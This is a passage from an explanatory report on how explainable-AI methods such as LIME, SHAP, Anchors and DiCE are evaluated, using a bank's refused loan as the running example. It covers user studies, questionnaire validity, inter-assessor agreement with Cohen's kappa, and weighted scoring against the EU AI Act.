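To test whether the score tracked real ability, Schuff and colleagues had another 200 people predict the outputs of a system that classified the sentiment of texts. Some participants saw explanations, and the system behaved more randomly for some than for others. People with higher scores tended to make more correct predictions, which is evidence that the questionnaire is valid. By contrast, people who trusted the system more tended to predict its outputs less well.

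But the explanations raised people's scores without improving their predictions, and extra randomness made their predictions worse without lowering their scores. So the questionnaire can be misleading about which explanation helps people, even if it helps identify who understands a system. For example, if explanations make everyone feel a little more confident, the most confident people may still predict best, although nobody has learned anything. To compare explanations, the bank needs a questionnaire that researchers have validated for that purpose.

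*An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI*, a 2024 guide, advises researchers to specify the field and the users for which they have validated an instrument. For example, Schuff and colleagues recruited online workers in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, but people who have been refused loans might read the same six statements differently.

Researchers also alter questionnaires, which weakens any evidence of their validity. Kim and colleagues found four studies that used a well-known scale for satisfaction with explanations, and none used it in its original form. Two dropped one of its nine items, one dropped four, and the last didn't specify which items it kept. Rossberg and colleagues removed two items from a 12-item scale, and they acknowledge that nobody had formally validated it.

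### Predicting what the model will do

Performance tests don't rely on people's beliefs about their own understanding, but they are easy to design badly. Suppose the bank showed people the SHAP chart for the refused loan and asked them to predict the decision. The contributions add up to 0.42, below the cut-off of 0.50, so people could get the right answer by simple addition, without learning anything about how the model treats other applicants.

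Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two tests to measure whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. In the first, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the second, students saw a case and its output and predicted the model's output for an altered version, before and after seeing an explanation of the original. The model was wrong on about half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the true answer.

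Thirty-two students completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. Some worked with film reviews, and others with census records that a model used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table shows the census results, along with students' ratings from 1 to 7 of how well the explanations showed the model's reasons. Prototype explanations compare a case with a typical example, decision boundary explanations show a series of changes that flips the output, and the composite combines the other four types.

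| Method | Average rating | Change in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.25 |
| Composite | 5.10 | +0.33 |
| Anchors | 4.99 | +5.01 |
| Decision boundary | 4.61 | +5.27 |
| Prototype | 4.20 | +1.68 |

On tabular data, only LIME's improvement was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. On film reviews, LIME's improvement was 0.99 points, and no method had a significant effect. Hase and Bansal made ten such comparisons across the two types of data. If no method worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result as extreme as LIME's on tabular data would still be about 13%. That result is encouraging for LIME, but it needs repeating.

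*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP by asking 46 people with experience of machine learning or data science to predict a model's output. The model classed Boston apartments as low, medium or high in price. LIME explanations were given to 24 participants and SHAP explanations to the other 22. Each person first saw explanations for three apartments, then predicted the model's output for two others that it had misclassified. Later, they saw more explanations, including some for misclassified and counterfactual examples, and tried the same two apartments again.

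| Explanations seen | Correct predictions with SHAP | Correct predictions with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Three apartments | 15 of 44 | 20 of 48 |
| With misclassified and counterfactual examples added | 23 of 44 | 31 of 48 |

At first, the SHAP group did about as well as if they had guessed among three prices, although these were hard cases. Jalali and colleagues also scored each person across several questions about how the model worked. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly in the first round, but the LIME group scored significantly higher in the second. The counts in the table did not differ significantly in either round.

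Both groups improved, but some of the improvement may have come from practice, because they answered the same questions about the same apartments twice. A group that repeated the task without extra examples would have shown how much. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design.

Jalali and colleagues also replaced the feature names with F1 to F5, because participants in a trial had relied on what they knew about topics such as crime rates instead of reading the explanations. This was sensible for testing whether people could follow the charts, but the results can't show how LIME or SHAP performs when features have names that people in the field would recognise. Such names are central to domain-bound explanation.

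### Knowing when to believe the model

A credit officer may care more about spotting the model's mistakes than about predicting its output. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested whether explanations help people spot mistakes, using 139 participants and six explanation methods. Participants saw a photograph, its correct label and one explanation, but not the model's answer, and had to say whether the model had been right. It was right half the time, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

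Five of the methods produced heatmaps. The sixth showed the model's confidence scores for its top three answers. In the table, "trusting" is the share of the model's correct answers that participants judged correct, and "questioning" is the share of its wrong answers that they judged wrong. The last column, calculated from those two, shows how often participants said the model was wrong.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Trusting | Questioning | Said "wrong" |
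|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 69.8% | 75.2% | 64.4% | 45% |
| GradCAM | 60.3% | 78.4% | 42.1% | 32% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 58.3% | 74.8% | 41.7% | 33% |
| SHAP | 55.8% | 33.5% | 78.1% | 72% |
| LIME | 54.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 46% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.2% | 56.1% | 50.4% | 47% |

In the study by Labarta and colleagues, people who saw SHAP's heatmaps said the model was wrong 72% of the time, so they caught many mistakes but also rejected two-thirds of its correct answers. The paper concludes that SHAP was by far the best method for helping people question the model, but someone who always said "wrong" would score 100% for questioning. SHAP's heatmaps seem to have done more to make people suspicious than to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GradCAM instead made people more inclined to believe the model, whether or not it was right.

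Confidence scores were the most helpful overall, though they give no reasons. Telling the refused applicant that the model was 58% confident wouldn't explain the refusal. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes another experiment in which explanations didn't significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them confidence scores. If the bank only wants its officers to catch more mistakes, it should include confidence scores in its trial as a cheap alternative to explanations.

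The test's setup was also artificial, because officers would normally know the model's decision but not the correct one, whereas these participants knew the correct answer but not the model's. The test could also penalise a good explanation. If a model recognises a horse by the photographer's tag in the corner of the picture, an accurate heatmap will highlight the tag. A participant might then reasonably say that the model was wrong, and the test would count this as an error because the model had correctly answered "horse".

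### Whether ratings track performance

If ratings rose and fell with performance, the bank could replace an expensive test with a short questionnaire. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed why this is risky. They asked people to judge whether the fat content of meals exceeded a given percentage, and gave them advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Each person saw two kinds of explanation: pictures of similar meals, and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

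In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the system would decide. In another, 102 people made their own decisions, 65 of them with both advice and explanations.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the system | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when making their own decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
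| Correct decisions when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions preferred the lists and trusted them more, but they resisted bad advice better with the pictures. Their ratings of how well they understood the system didn't differ significantly between the two. Overall accuracy was about the same because the advice was usually right, so the mismatch between what people preferred and what helped them resist bad advice matters most to someone who wants explanations to expose mistakes.

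The preference also reversed between the two tasks. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who had to predict what the system would do had to study the explanations, and so favoured the ones that took less effort, while people making their own decisions could skip the explanation and follow the advice. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the pictures, as in the prediction task. The group was small, but the result suggests that even asking people to describe their thoughts can change which explanation they favour. Performance on an artificial task can mislead too. People predicted the system equally well with both kinds of explanation, but when making their own decisions they resisted bad advice better with one kind than the other.

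Hase and Bansal looked for a link between ratings and performance among individual answers. On the census data, they estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 changed the chance of a correct prediction by between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. That range includes zero, but also an effect large enough to be useful, and they acknowledge that they haven't ruled out a link. Their results across methods were also mixed, since LIME had both the best rating and the largest improvement, but the composite had the second-best rating and almost no improvement.

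Some of Jalali and colleagues' participants misjudged their own understanding. When the researchers asked 20 of them to compare two apartments from an earlier exercise, 15 said the second was easier, but none of the 15 had answered its questions correctly. Participants' confidence matched their scores in the SHAP group but not in the LIME group, so comparing the two methods by confidence would have been unfair.

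Later work reports similar findings. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test results, and that users were satisfied even with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. Testing was better at identifying the explanations that helped. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites a comparison of three saliency methods in which the best method depended on whether the methods were judged by people's reports, their performance or automated metrics.

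Ratings sometimes give information about performance, as Schuff and colleagues' questionnaire did, but not reliably enough to replace a test. They are still the right measure of some things the bank may care about, such as whether applicants find a letter cold or tiring. An applicant who does may stop reading it, even if it would have scored well in a test. Satisfaction is therefore part of user-friendliness, but the bank shouldn't report it as understanding.

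### Narrow audiences, small samples and poor measures

Critics object that each user study covers one audience and one task. Kim and colleagues found that 43% of the studies they reviewed used people who would never use the system, often recruited online. They also describe interviews at two financial organisations whose staff saw similar lists of important features. Staff who approved credit could check the features one by one, but fraud investigators needed to combine them into a plausible story, which the list didn't help them do.

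The best reply is to test explanations with the people who will use them, on the task they will use them for. If the bank can recruit its own applicants, it doesn't need to know how students would read its letter. The result will be more useful to the bank, though less so to everyone else.

Studies that test the right people are often small. In Kim and colleagues' review, studies with expert users had an average of 24 participants, and one had only two. Suppose officers catch 60% of mistaken refusals without explanations and the bank hopes to raise this to 75%. If each officer judged a single case, the bank would need about 150 officers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The bank would need fewer officers if each judged many cases, but 20 answers from one officer give less information than one answer from each of 20 officers. A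 study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one.

A third complaint is that researchers measure the wrong thing. Simone Stumpf, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, made this complaint in a talk at a 2025 seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany. *Explainability in Focus*, the seminar report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises the talk. Explanations were originally meant to help users without AI expertise understand a system and trust it appropriately, according to Stumpf. Many researchers never test their explanations on people, she said, and those who do have no consistent set of measures for understanding, satisfaction, trust and reliance.

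Better studies could answer this criticism of current practice. The seminar report recommends measuring both how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually do, so that researchers can detect overconfidence. It also advises analysing each question separately, since a total score can hide a point that everybody misunderstood. Another speaker, Timo Speith, wanted researchers to distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding the output or the model. For example, an applicant who correctly repeats that an income of $48,000 would have been enough understands the explanation, but may not know what else the model considers.

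### Language models in place of users

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried simulating them. *VirtualXAI* (Makridis, Koukos and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to generate 1,000 life stories, then selected 100 and based virtual users of different ages, professions and levels of AI expertise on them. GPT-4o-mini then answered a questionnaire as each user, rating SHAP, LIME and two methods that describe a model's overall behaviour.

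Partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one feature, got the highest ratings in nearly every field. Makridis and colleagues infer that users find these plots particularly intuitive, but they report no comparison with ratings from real people. The ratings may reflect descriptions of the plots in the language model's training data. The applicant also couldn't learn from a plot of average behaviour why the bank refused this particular loan.

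Researchers could check simulated users by repeating an unpublished experiment with them and comparing the results with those from the real participants. Choudhury and colleagues similarly tested their much simpler model of applicants' preferences against people's actual choices. Even if simulated ratings passed such a check, they would still be a weak guide to performance, as real ratings are.

Simulating performance is even harder, because a language model may do well where people struggle. One of Jalali and colleagues' participants complained that SHAP's charts had "too many bars and numbers", and that finding each feature's contribution was tiring. A language model given the same numbers as text might have no difficulty with them. Simulated users could help the bank find confusing sentences before it recruits applicants, but they can't yet replace them.

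### How far a result reaches

User studies can support general claims when there are enough of them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) which found that explanations improve people's performance on average. The size of the benefit seems to depend on the type of explanation, the task and the users' expertise, so the bank can't use the average to choose a method.

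Results for a single method vary too much for one study to show how good it is. LIME helped students predict the output of a model of people's incomes, but researchers who worked with professional fraud analysts report on the website AIhub that LIME, SHAP and a third method did not improve the analysts' decisions. Both results can be correct, because the students were trying to predict a model's output, while the analysts were trying to catch fraud and already knew a great deal about it.

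Suppose the bank tests its letters and finds that 80% of refused applicants can name a change that would reverse the decision after reading the version with SHAP and DiCE, compared with 50% after reading a plain refusal. With enough applicants, the bank could claim that the new letter helps similar people identify such a change under its current model. To claim that SHAP and DiCE are intuitive methods, it would need similar results with other models, readers and ways of presenting the explanations, and it would still have to say which task the readers could do.

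## Whether different assessors would fill in the same table

One assessor filled in all 24 cells of the bank's table. Suppose two of the bank's analysts, Ana and Ben, fill it in again without consulting each other. If Ben enters "Yes" where Ana enters "No", the bank might choose a different pair of methods depending on whose table it reads. A presence table is informative only if its entries depend on the explanation methods and not on the assessor. Published surveys allow a rough test, because several teams have filled in the same cells for LIME, SHAP and Anchors.

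### The same cells in three publications

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* classifies 17 methods in one table. Bodria and colleagues use separate tables for tabular data, images and text. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) compares ten methods that companies might use to comply with the European Union's AI Act.

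| Question | *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* | Bodria and colleagues | Sovrano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of LIME | Local | Local | Local |
| Scope of SHAP | Local | Both for tabular data, local for images | Both |
| Scope of Anchors | Not covered | Both for tabular data, local for text | Local |
| Does SHAP work with any model? | Yes | Only one version does | Yes |
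| Data that Anchors accepts | Not covered | Only tabular data in one table, only text in another | Not recorded |

The publications agree fully only about LIME. The other differences have three causes: definitions, versions and mistakes.

The disagreement about SHAP's scope comes from the definition of "global". SHAP divides a single output among one applicant's features, which makes it local. But the bank could average the size of each feature's contribution over all its customers to rank the features for the whole model. An assessor who considers only the basic calculation will enter "local", and one who includes the summary will enter "both". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* has one row for Shapley values and SHAP together and describes the calculation, so "local" is reasonable there.

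Sovrano and colleagues' written rule is to classify scope by a method's "native explanatory unit". For SHAP, that unit seems to be a single output, but they enter "both" because SHAP also supports global summaries. By that reasoning, LIME should get "both" too, since the paper that introduced it describes how to select a varied set of explanations to represent the whole model. In Sovrano and colleagues' framework, SHAP ranks first for the technical documentation of a whole system, but it would be disqualified if they changed its scope to "local", because methods that are only local can't be used for that purpose.

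Anchors is hard to classify because its rules fall between the two categories. The rule for the refused loan covers every applicant who meets its two conditions, which is more than one decision but much less than the whole model. Sokol and Flach's middle category, the cohort, would fit better, but none of these tables uses it.

Assessors disagree about whether SHAP works with any model because it has several versions. Bodria and colleagues explain that only the KernelSHAP program works with any model. A single row for SHAP can therefore combine the advantages of versions that nobody can use together. Sovrano and colleagues list SHAP as working with any model, but they base its top marks for faithfulness on exact values and warn that KernelSHAP's approximations can be less faithful. If the bank's model had too many inputs for an exact calculation, the bank would usually have to choose between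 exact values and a version that works with any model.

Assessors also disagree about DiCE. The bank's table lists it as working with only some models, whereas Sovrano and colleagues list it among methods that work with any model. Both can be right only if they refer to different versions of DiCE.

Other differences are mistakes. Bodria and colleagues define a model-agnostic method as one that can explain any model. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces an output back through the layers of a neural network, so it isn't model-agnostic, yet they label it agnostic in one table and specific in another. Their entries for Anchors are also wrong when read separately, possibly because each table covers one type of data. Anchors accepts both tabular data and text, but a reader who saw only the table for tabular data would conclude that it can't explain a text classifier.

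These questions are among the easiest in any presence table, and specialists still answered some of them differently. But a reader who knows the definition and the version can work out which answer is right.

### Categories that overlap

In some tables, the assessor must choose one category even when several apply. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examines eleven papers that sort explanation methods. They classify LIME variously as a surrogate model, as explanation by simplification and as feature importance. The first two labels mean the same thing here, so a newcomer could easily overestimate how much the papers disagree.

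The papers also classify two methods for neural networks differently. Integrated Gradients measures the network's sensitivity to each feature (the gradient) at a series of points between a neutral input and the real one. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity for the real input with its activity for a neutral one, and traces the difference back through the layers. One paper puts DeepLIFT with methods that alter the input and Integrated Gradients with methods that use gradients. Another puts Integrated Gradients with methods that alter the input and DeepLIFT with methods that exploit the network's structure. Both methods use an alternative input and the network's internals, so the classification depends on which of these characteristics the assessor considers more important.

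Speith proposes classifying how a method works separately from what it produces, and allowing more than one answer where several apply. Ana and Ben would then have no reason to disagree about which description of LIME comes first.

### What a tick for "intuitive" leaves out

If two assessors disagree about whether SHAP is global, they can settle the question by agreeing on a definition of "global". A tick for "intuitive" is harder to check because the reader can't see how intuitive a method had to be to earn it, for which audience, or on what evidence.

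Suppose Ana and Ben both use students' ratings of the census explanations in Hase and Bansal's experiment, where LIME scored 5.36 out of 7 and Anchors scored 4.99. If Ana requires a score of at least 5 and Ben requires at least 4, the midpoint of the scale, Ana ticks only LIME and Ben ticks both methods.

Ben might instead decide that an intuitive explanation should help people predict the model's output. In the same experiment, neither method significantly improved students' predictions for film reviews, so he would leave both cells empty. If he were choosing a method for the bank's fraud analysts, he might also give more weight to the study in which LIME and SHAP did not improve fraud analysts' decisions.

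Ana and Ben could fill in these cells differently without either being wrong. Readers also couldn't correct these entries, unlike the one for layer-wise relevance propagation, because they wouldn't know what they mean. For example, they might take a tick based on students' ratings to mean that loan applicants will understand the explanation.

### Nearly 250 properties and too many names

At the Dagstuhl seminar that Stumpf and colleagues organised, Speith presented preliminary results from a review of ways to classify evaluation methods. In 160 publications, he found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explanation systems. This count overstates the number of distinct properties because many of the terms are synonyms or overlap.

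The seminar's participants preferred "fidelity" to "faithfulness", which can suggest belief or trust. They also noted that other researchers call stability "consistency" or "robustness", but Nauta and colleagues use "consistency" only for identical inputs. Sovrano and colleagues use "stability" both for robustness and for one of its two parts. If Ana's table has a row for consistency and Ben's has one for stability, a reader can't tell from the names whether Ana and Ben assessed the same thing.

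Assessors can also use the same word and nearly the same definition but reach opposite grades. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) grade rule-based methods high on stability and feature attribution low. Sovrano and colleagues give SHAP a 4 out of 5 for stability, on a scale that starts at 1, but give Anchors and decision trees a 1. Both papers define stability as similar inputs getting similar explanations.

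The reasons Sovrano and colleagues give help explain the contradiction. They mark Anchors down because its search is random, so rerunning it on the same applicant may produce a different rule. They mark SHAP up because its results are usually stable when the model and input stay the same. Both reasons concern rerunning a method, although their definition concerns changing the input. By contrast, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues criticise SHAP and LIME because similar inputs can get very different explanations.

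The answer also depends on the type of rule. A finished decision tree applies the same rule to otherwise identical applicants who earn $38,000 and $38,100, unless a cut-off lies between those incomes. But rebuilding the tree from slightly different data might produce different rules. An assessor could therefore call the finished tree "stable" but not the process of building it. Separate rows for reruns, small changes to the input and small changes to the training data would remove much of the disagreement.

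### Who chooses the rows

Authors have great freedom in choosing which properties to compare because so many are available. Researchers who propose a new method usually choose the rows of their table and fill in the column for their own work.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* contains a simple example. Besides its table of methods, it has a table comparing it with 15 other surveys on one property, whether the survey demonstrates different methods on a shared task. Only this paper gets a tick. A shared task helps readers who want to compare outputs, but, as with the survey of visual recognition, other properties could have favoured a different survey.

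The table in *XALIGN* also shows how the wording of entries can make columns hard to compare. XALIGN is an interface that displays if-then rules beside attributions from LIME and two versions of SHAP, so that users can see where they conflict. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues compare it with the two kinds of explanation it displays. The table shows the rows in which they grade those two, with XALIGN's entries paraphrased:

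| Property | Feature attribution | Rule-based methods | XALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalability | High | Low | Limited, because it has to extract rules |
| Human alignment | Low | High | Users can compare explanations with what they know of the field |
| Stability | Low | High | Users can see where methods conflict |
| Actionability | Moderate | High | Users can see ranges of values and the cut-offs in rules |

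The columns for feature attribution and rules contain grades, but XALIGN's column contains descriptions. The scalability entry includes a limitation, so the column isn't uniformly favorable. The descriptions may be more accurate than grades. As Kathirgamanathan and colleagues explain, the interface lets users check where a model is stable and where it isn't, but doesn't make the model stable.

Making instability visible is different from being stable. XALIGN displays the same kind of attributions that the table grades "Low" for stability, and showing them beside rules doesn't make them more stable. A reader who skims the row could take XALIGN's entry as an improvement on "Low". The table would be clearer with a separate row for whether a tool helps users detect instability. XALIGN would get "Yes" in that row and "Not applicable" for its own stability.

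A row for how easily beginners can use each tool would also have been informative. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues tested XALIGN with three specialists, and the one without a background in explanation methods found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions. One person's difficulty is weak evidence, but a bank would want to know whether beginners struggle with the interface before giving it to its credit officers.

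### When the answer depends on the model

Even with clear definitions, assessors may disagree about a property that depends on more than the explanation method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) argues that researchers can't call a model's explanations stable without specifying which method produced them.

They trained three neural networks to classify chest X-rays as normal or as showing one of four conditions. They used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of GradCAM, to make heatmaps for each network before and after fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adjusts more of the network. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, to avoid counting changes that came from correcting a mistake.

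For each image, they divided the area that both heatmaps highlighted by the area that at least one highlighted. A score of 1 means the highlighted areas were identical, and 0 means they didn't overlap.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The network that looks most stable is InceptionV3 with LayerCAM but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. The networks classified the X-rays about equally well, so their accuracy would not have revealed this difference. The effect of changing the explanation method also depended on the disease. For InceptionV3, switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ reduced the overlap from 0.720 to 0.404 on images of COVID-19, but only from 0.767 to 0.725 on images of lung opacity.

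Elangovan and Ting mainly compare models, whereas a presence table compares methods. LayerCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM++ on all three networks, so their main results don't show that the order of the methods depends on the model. But whether a method gets a tick does depend on the model. If a method needs a score of 0.65 to count as stable, both methods pass on DenseNet201 and both fail on ResNet50V2. Ana and Ben could use the same definition, threshold and images and still fill in the whole row differently because they tested different networks.

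The data set can also change how methods rank. When Bodria and colleagues measured stability, LIME did better than SHAP on some data sets and worse on others. The table therefore can't have one correct stability entry for LIME.

The X-ray experiment covers only two closely related methods and one medical task. It measures how much heatmaps change when the model changes. High overlap isn't necessarily good, because a faithful heatmap should change if the network starts to rely on different parts of the image. An edge detector that ignored the network would score a perfect 1. This is another reason to specify which kind of stability an entry describes.

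A table could have one column for each combination of method and model, but four methods and three models would need 12 columns. The bank has only one model to explain, so it could keep one column per method and write the model's name above the table. A survey for general readers could give a range, such as "0.52 to 0.78 on three image networks" for LayerCAM. Some properties can keep a single entry per method because they follow from the form of the explanation, such as whether the method names a change that would reverse a refusal.

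### Making the entries repeatable

Written definitions would settle many of the disagreements about scope. The bank could call a method global only if its standard output describes the whole model, without an extra step such as averaging. SHAP would then be local. Someone else might prefer a broader definition, but Ana and Ben would both know which one to apply. The definition should also specify the version of the method and, as Sokol and Flach recommend, whether the entry describes the algorithm or an implementation.

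A definition of intuitiveness has to include an audience, a task and a threshold. For example, an explanation could count as intuitive if at least 70% of refused applicants, after two minutes with it and no help, correctly predict the decision on an altered application. The bank might reasonably have chosen 60% or 80%, but readers who disagree with the threshold can see what it was.

Evidence in each cell would help readers catch mistakes. An entry could cite the documentation that lists the data a method accepts, or give a test result. Ana might add "same leading feature in 14 of 20 runs, default settings, refused loan application" to her cross for LIME's stability. Ben could then repeat the runs, and a reader who considers 14 out of 20 good enough could disagree with the cross. Ana would still have to judge which test matters.

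An "unknown" entry would stop assessors from having to guess. Without one, a method that failed a test and an untested method can both get a cross. Sovrano and colleagues designed their scoring formula to give no credit when a method's documentation doesn't cover a required property, so that developers can't gain by leaving out bad news. That incentive is sensible, but the formula makes missing evidence look like a bad result. The bank could require evidence before it buys a method and still record the current answer as unknown. "Not applicable" needs a separate entry because further testing couldn't produce an answer.

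Definitions, evidence and "unknown" entries should make assessors agree more often, but testing this requires at least two people to fill in the table separately. Sovrano and colleagues instead had ChatGPT draft the grades, then reviewed and revised them, and settled their disagreements by going back to the literature together. They changed every grade ChatGPT had proposed, but a shared draft can still influence everyone who starts from it, and they don't report how often they disagreed. Discussion can improve the final table, but it is best to record the separate answers first.

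### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cells in which two assessors gave the same answer. This can look impressive even when they are mostly guessing. If Ana and Ben each tick nearly every cell, they will agree on most of them whatever the methods are like. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

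where pₒ is the share of cells on which the assessors agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each of them ticks. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose Ana and Ben separately fill in a 40-cell table that assesses ten explanation methods on four properties. They can check in the documentation whether each method works with any model and whether it names a change that would reverse the decision. The other two properties are intuitiveness and user-friendliness, which the bank hasn't defined.

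| Properties | Both tick | Neither ticks | Only Ana ticks | Only Ben ticks | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable (20 cells) | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Undefined (20 cells) | 12 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 70% | 0.20 |
| All (40 cells) | 22 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 82.5% | 0.62 |

For the undefined properties, Ana and Ben each ticked 15 of the 20 cells, or 0.75. By chance, both would tick a cell with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and neither would with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the expected agreement is 0.625. They agreed on 14 cells, or 0.70, which is only slightly better than chance and gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20.

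The combined kappa falls between 0.61 and 0.80, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale, so the bank could truthfully describe the whole table that way even though half of it is close to guesswork. Authors should therefore report kappa separately for each property, or at least for the checkable and the judged properties.

With only 20 cells, a single entry can change kappa considerably. If Ana removed one of the ticks that Ben didn't share, kappa for the undefined properties would rise from 0.20 to 0.375. Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. If Ana and Ben both ticked the same 18 of 20 cells and each ticked a different one of the remaining two, they would agree on 90% of the cells, but kappa would be about −0.05. Authors should print the counts alongside kappa, so that readers can tell whether a low value comes from frequent disagreement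 or from a row in which almost every method gets a tick.

For grades such as low, medium and high, weighted kappa gives more weight to a disagreement between low and high than to one between low and medium. Someone has to choose the weights, which again means assigning distances to an ordinal scale.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the entries are correct. If Ana and Ben both copied from the same survey, they would agree perfectly and repeat its mistakes. They could also agree on every cell of a table that left out the property the bank most needed. But a low kappa clearly indicates that the entries depend on the assessor. The bank could then have Ana and Ben rewrite the definition and try again on methods they haven't yet assessed. If they still disagreed about which methods were intuitive, the bank could replace the ticks in that row with their written reasons.

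## Whether ticks and grades can be added up to rank methods

Adding up ticks can put a method first even if it lacks a property the bank needs. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on all 24 cells of the bank's table for the refused loan, and their manager asks which method is best. SHAP has four ticks, LIME has three, and Anchors and DiCE have two each, plus a "Partly" for DiCE. By this count the bank should choose SHAP, but it has to offer applicants a remedy, and only DiCE provides one.

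### Counting ticks

SHAP has a tick in four rows, but that count doesn't measure how good SHAP is, because it gives every row the same weight. Equal weighting is still a choice, though people may count ticks to avoid making one. Here it treats keeping the bank's cut-offs private as exactly as important as telling an applicant how to get the loan.

The result also depends on how finely the assessor divides the rows. DiCE returns several remedies, makes them different from one another and keeps the changes small. If Ana gave each of these properties its own row, DiCE would gain three ticks and beat SHAP five to four. Ben could then add separate rows for whether an explanation shows the size of each input's effect, its direction, and a total that matches the model's output, and SHAP would win seven to five.

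Counting ticks also lets a trivial strength make up for a fault that rules a method out. If the bank's model is a random forest, DiCE as first published can't explain it. DiCE would lose only one tick for that, and would gain one back if the checklist had a row for clear documentation.

### Grades weighted by law

Weights and grades can correct some of these faults. Sovrano and colleagues use both to compare ten methods under the EU's AI Act. They prefer grades to yes-or-no entries because a method can then get credit for partly having a property, which avoids "the all-or-nothing artefacts of Boolean checklists". For example, they give SHAP 4 out of 5 and Anchors 3 for resistance to manipulation. In a yes-or-no table, either both methods would get the same entry or Anchors would get no credit.

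They grade seven properties, which they sort into three groups:

- faithfulness, which covers including only inputs that influenced the output, leaving out none that did, and describing the model's full reasoning
- robustness, which covers stability and resistance to manipulation
- complexity, which covers sparsity (using few features) and level of detail

The researchers based the grades, which ChatGPT first drafted, on published research about each method. They graded the methods relative to one another, so a 4 means that a method is better than those with a 3, not that it has a fixed amount of the property.

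The weights are based on the Act, whose requirements a legal expert on the team translated into properties. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The formula ignores properties that the Act doesn't require. It takes a weighted average within each group and then averages the groups, so adding rows to a group doesn't increase the group's influence. This fixes much of the problem with splitting properties, but someone still has to decide how many groups there are.

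Article 86 is the part of the Act closest to the refused loan. It entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions. As Sovrano and colleagues interpret it, the score is:

score = (F + R + C) / 3

F = (only relevant inputs + no omissions) / 2

R = (stability + 0.5 × resistance to manipulation) / 1.5

C = sparsity

The formula divides each grade by 5. SHAP has grades of 5 and 5 for faithfulness, 4 and 4 for robustness, and 3 for sparsity. Its three group scores are therefore 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.80. Anchors gets 0.70, 0.33 and 1.0, for an average of 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to help build a set of rules that imitates the model, gets 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, for an average of 0.67.

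The paper lists these as the top three, but DiCE and CEM also score 0.67 under its published grades, which ties them for third place. CEM looks for the smallest set of features whose presence or absence secures the output.

Sovrano and colleagues suggest reading the score as a percentage of alignment with the regulation, though they warn that it doesn't prove compliance. The percentage is misleading because a method with none of the required properties would be "20% aligned". A grade of 1 means the method lacks the property, but dividing by 5 turns that grade into 0.2.

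Even with weights, a strength can also hide a serious fault. Anchors comes second despite having the lowest possible grade for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory under Article 86. Its perfect grade for sparsity makes up the difference. Before scoring, the formula excludes methods of the wrong scope, such as partial dependence plots, which don't explain single decisions, but it keeps methods that fail a mandatory property.

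### What the gaps between grades decide

Dividing by 5 puts the same distance between every pair of neighbouring grades. But Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that these grades form an ordinal scale, so the step from 1 to 2 may differ in size from the step from 4 to 5. If the steps are unequal, the ranking may change.

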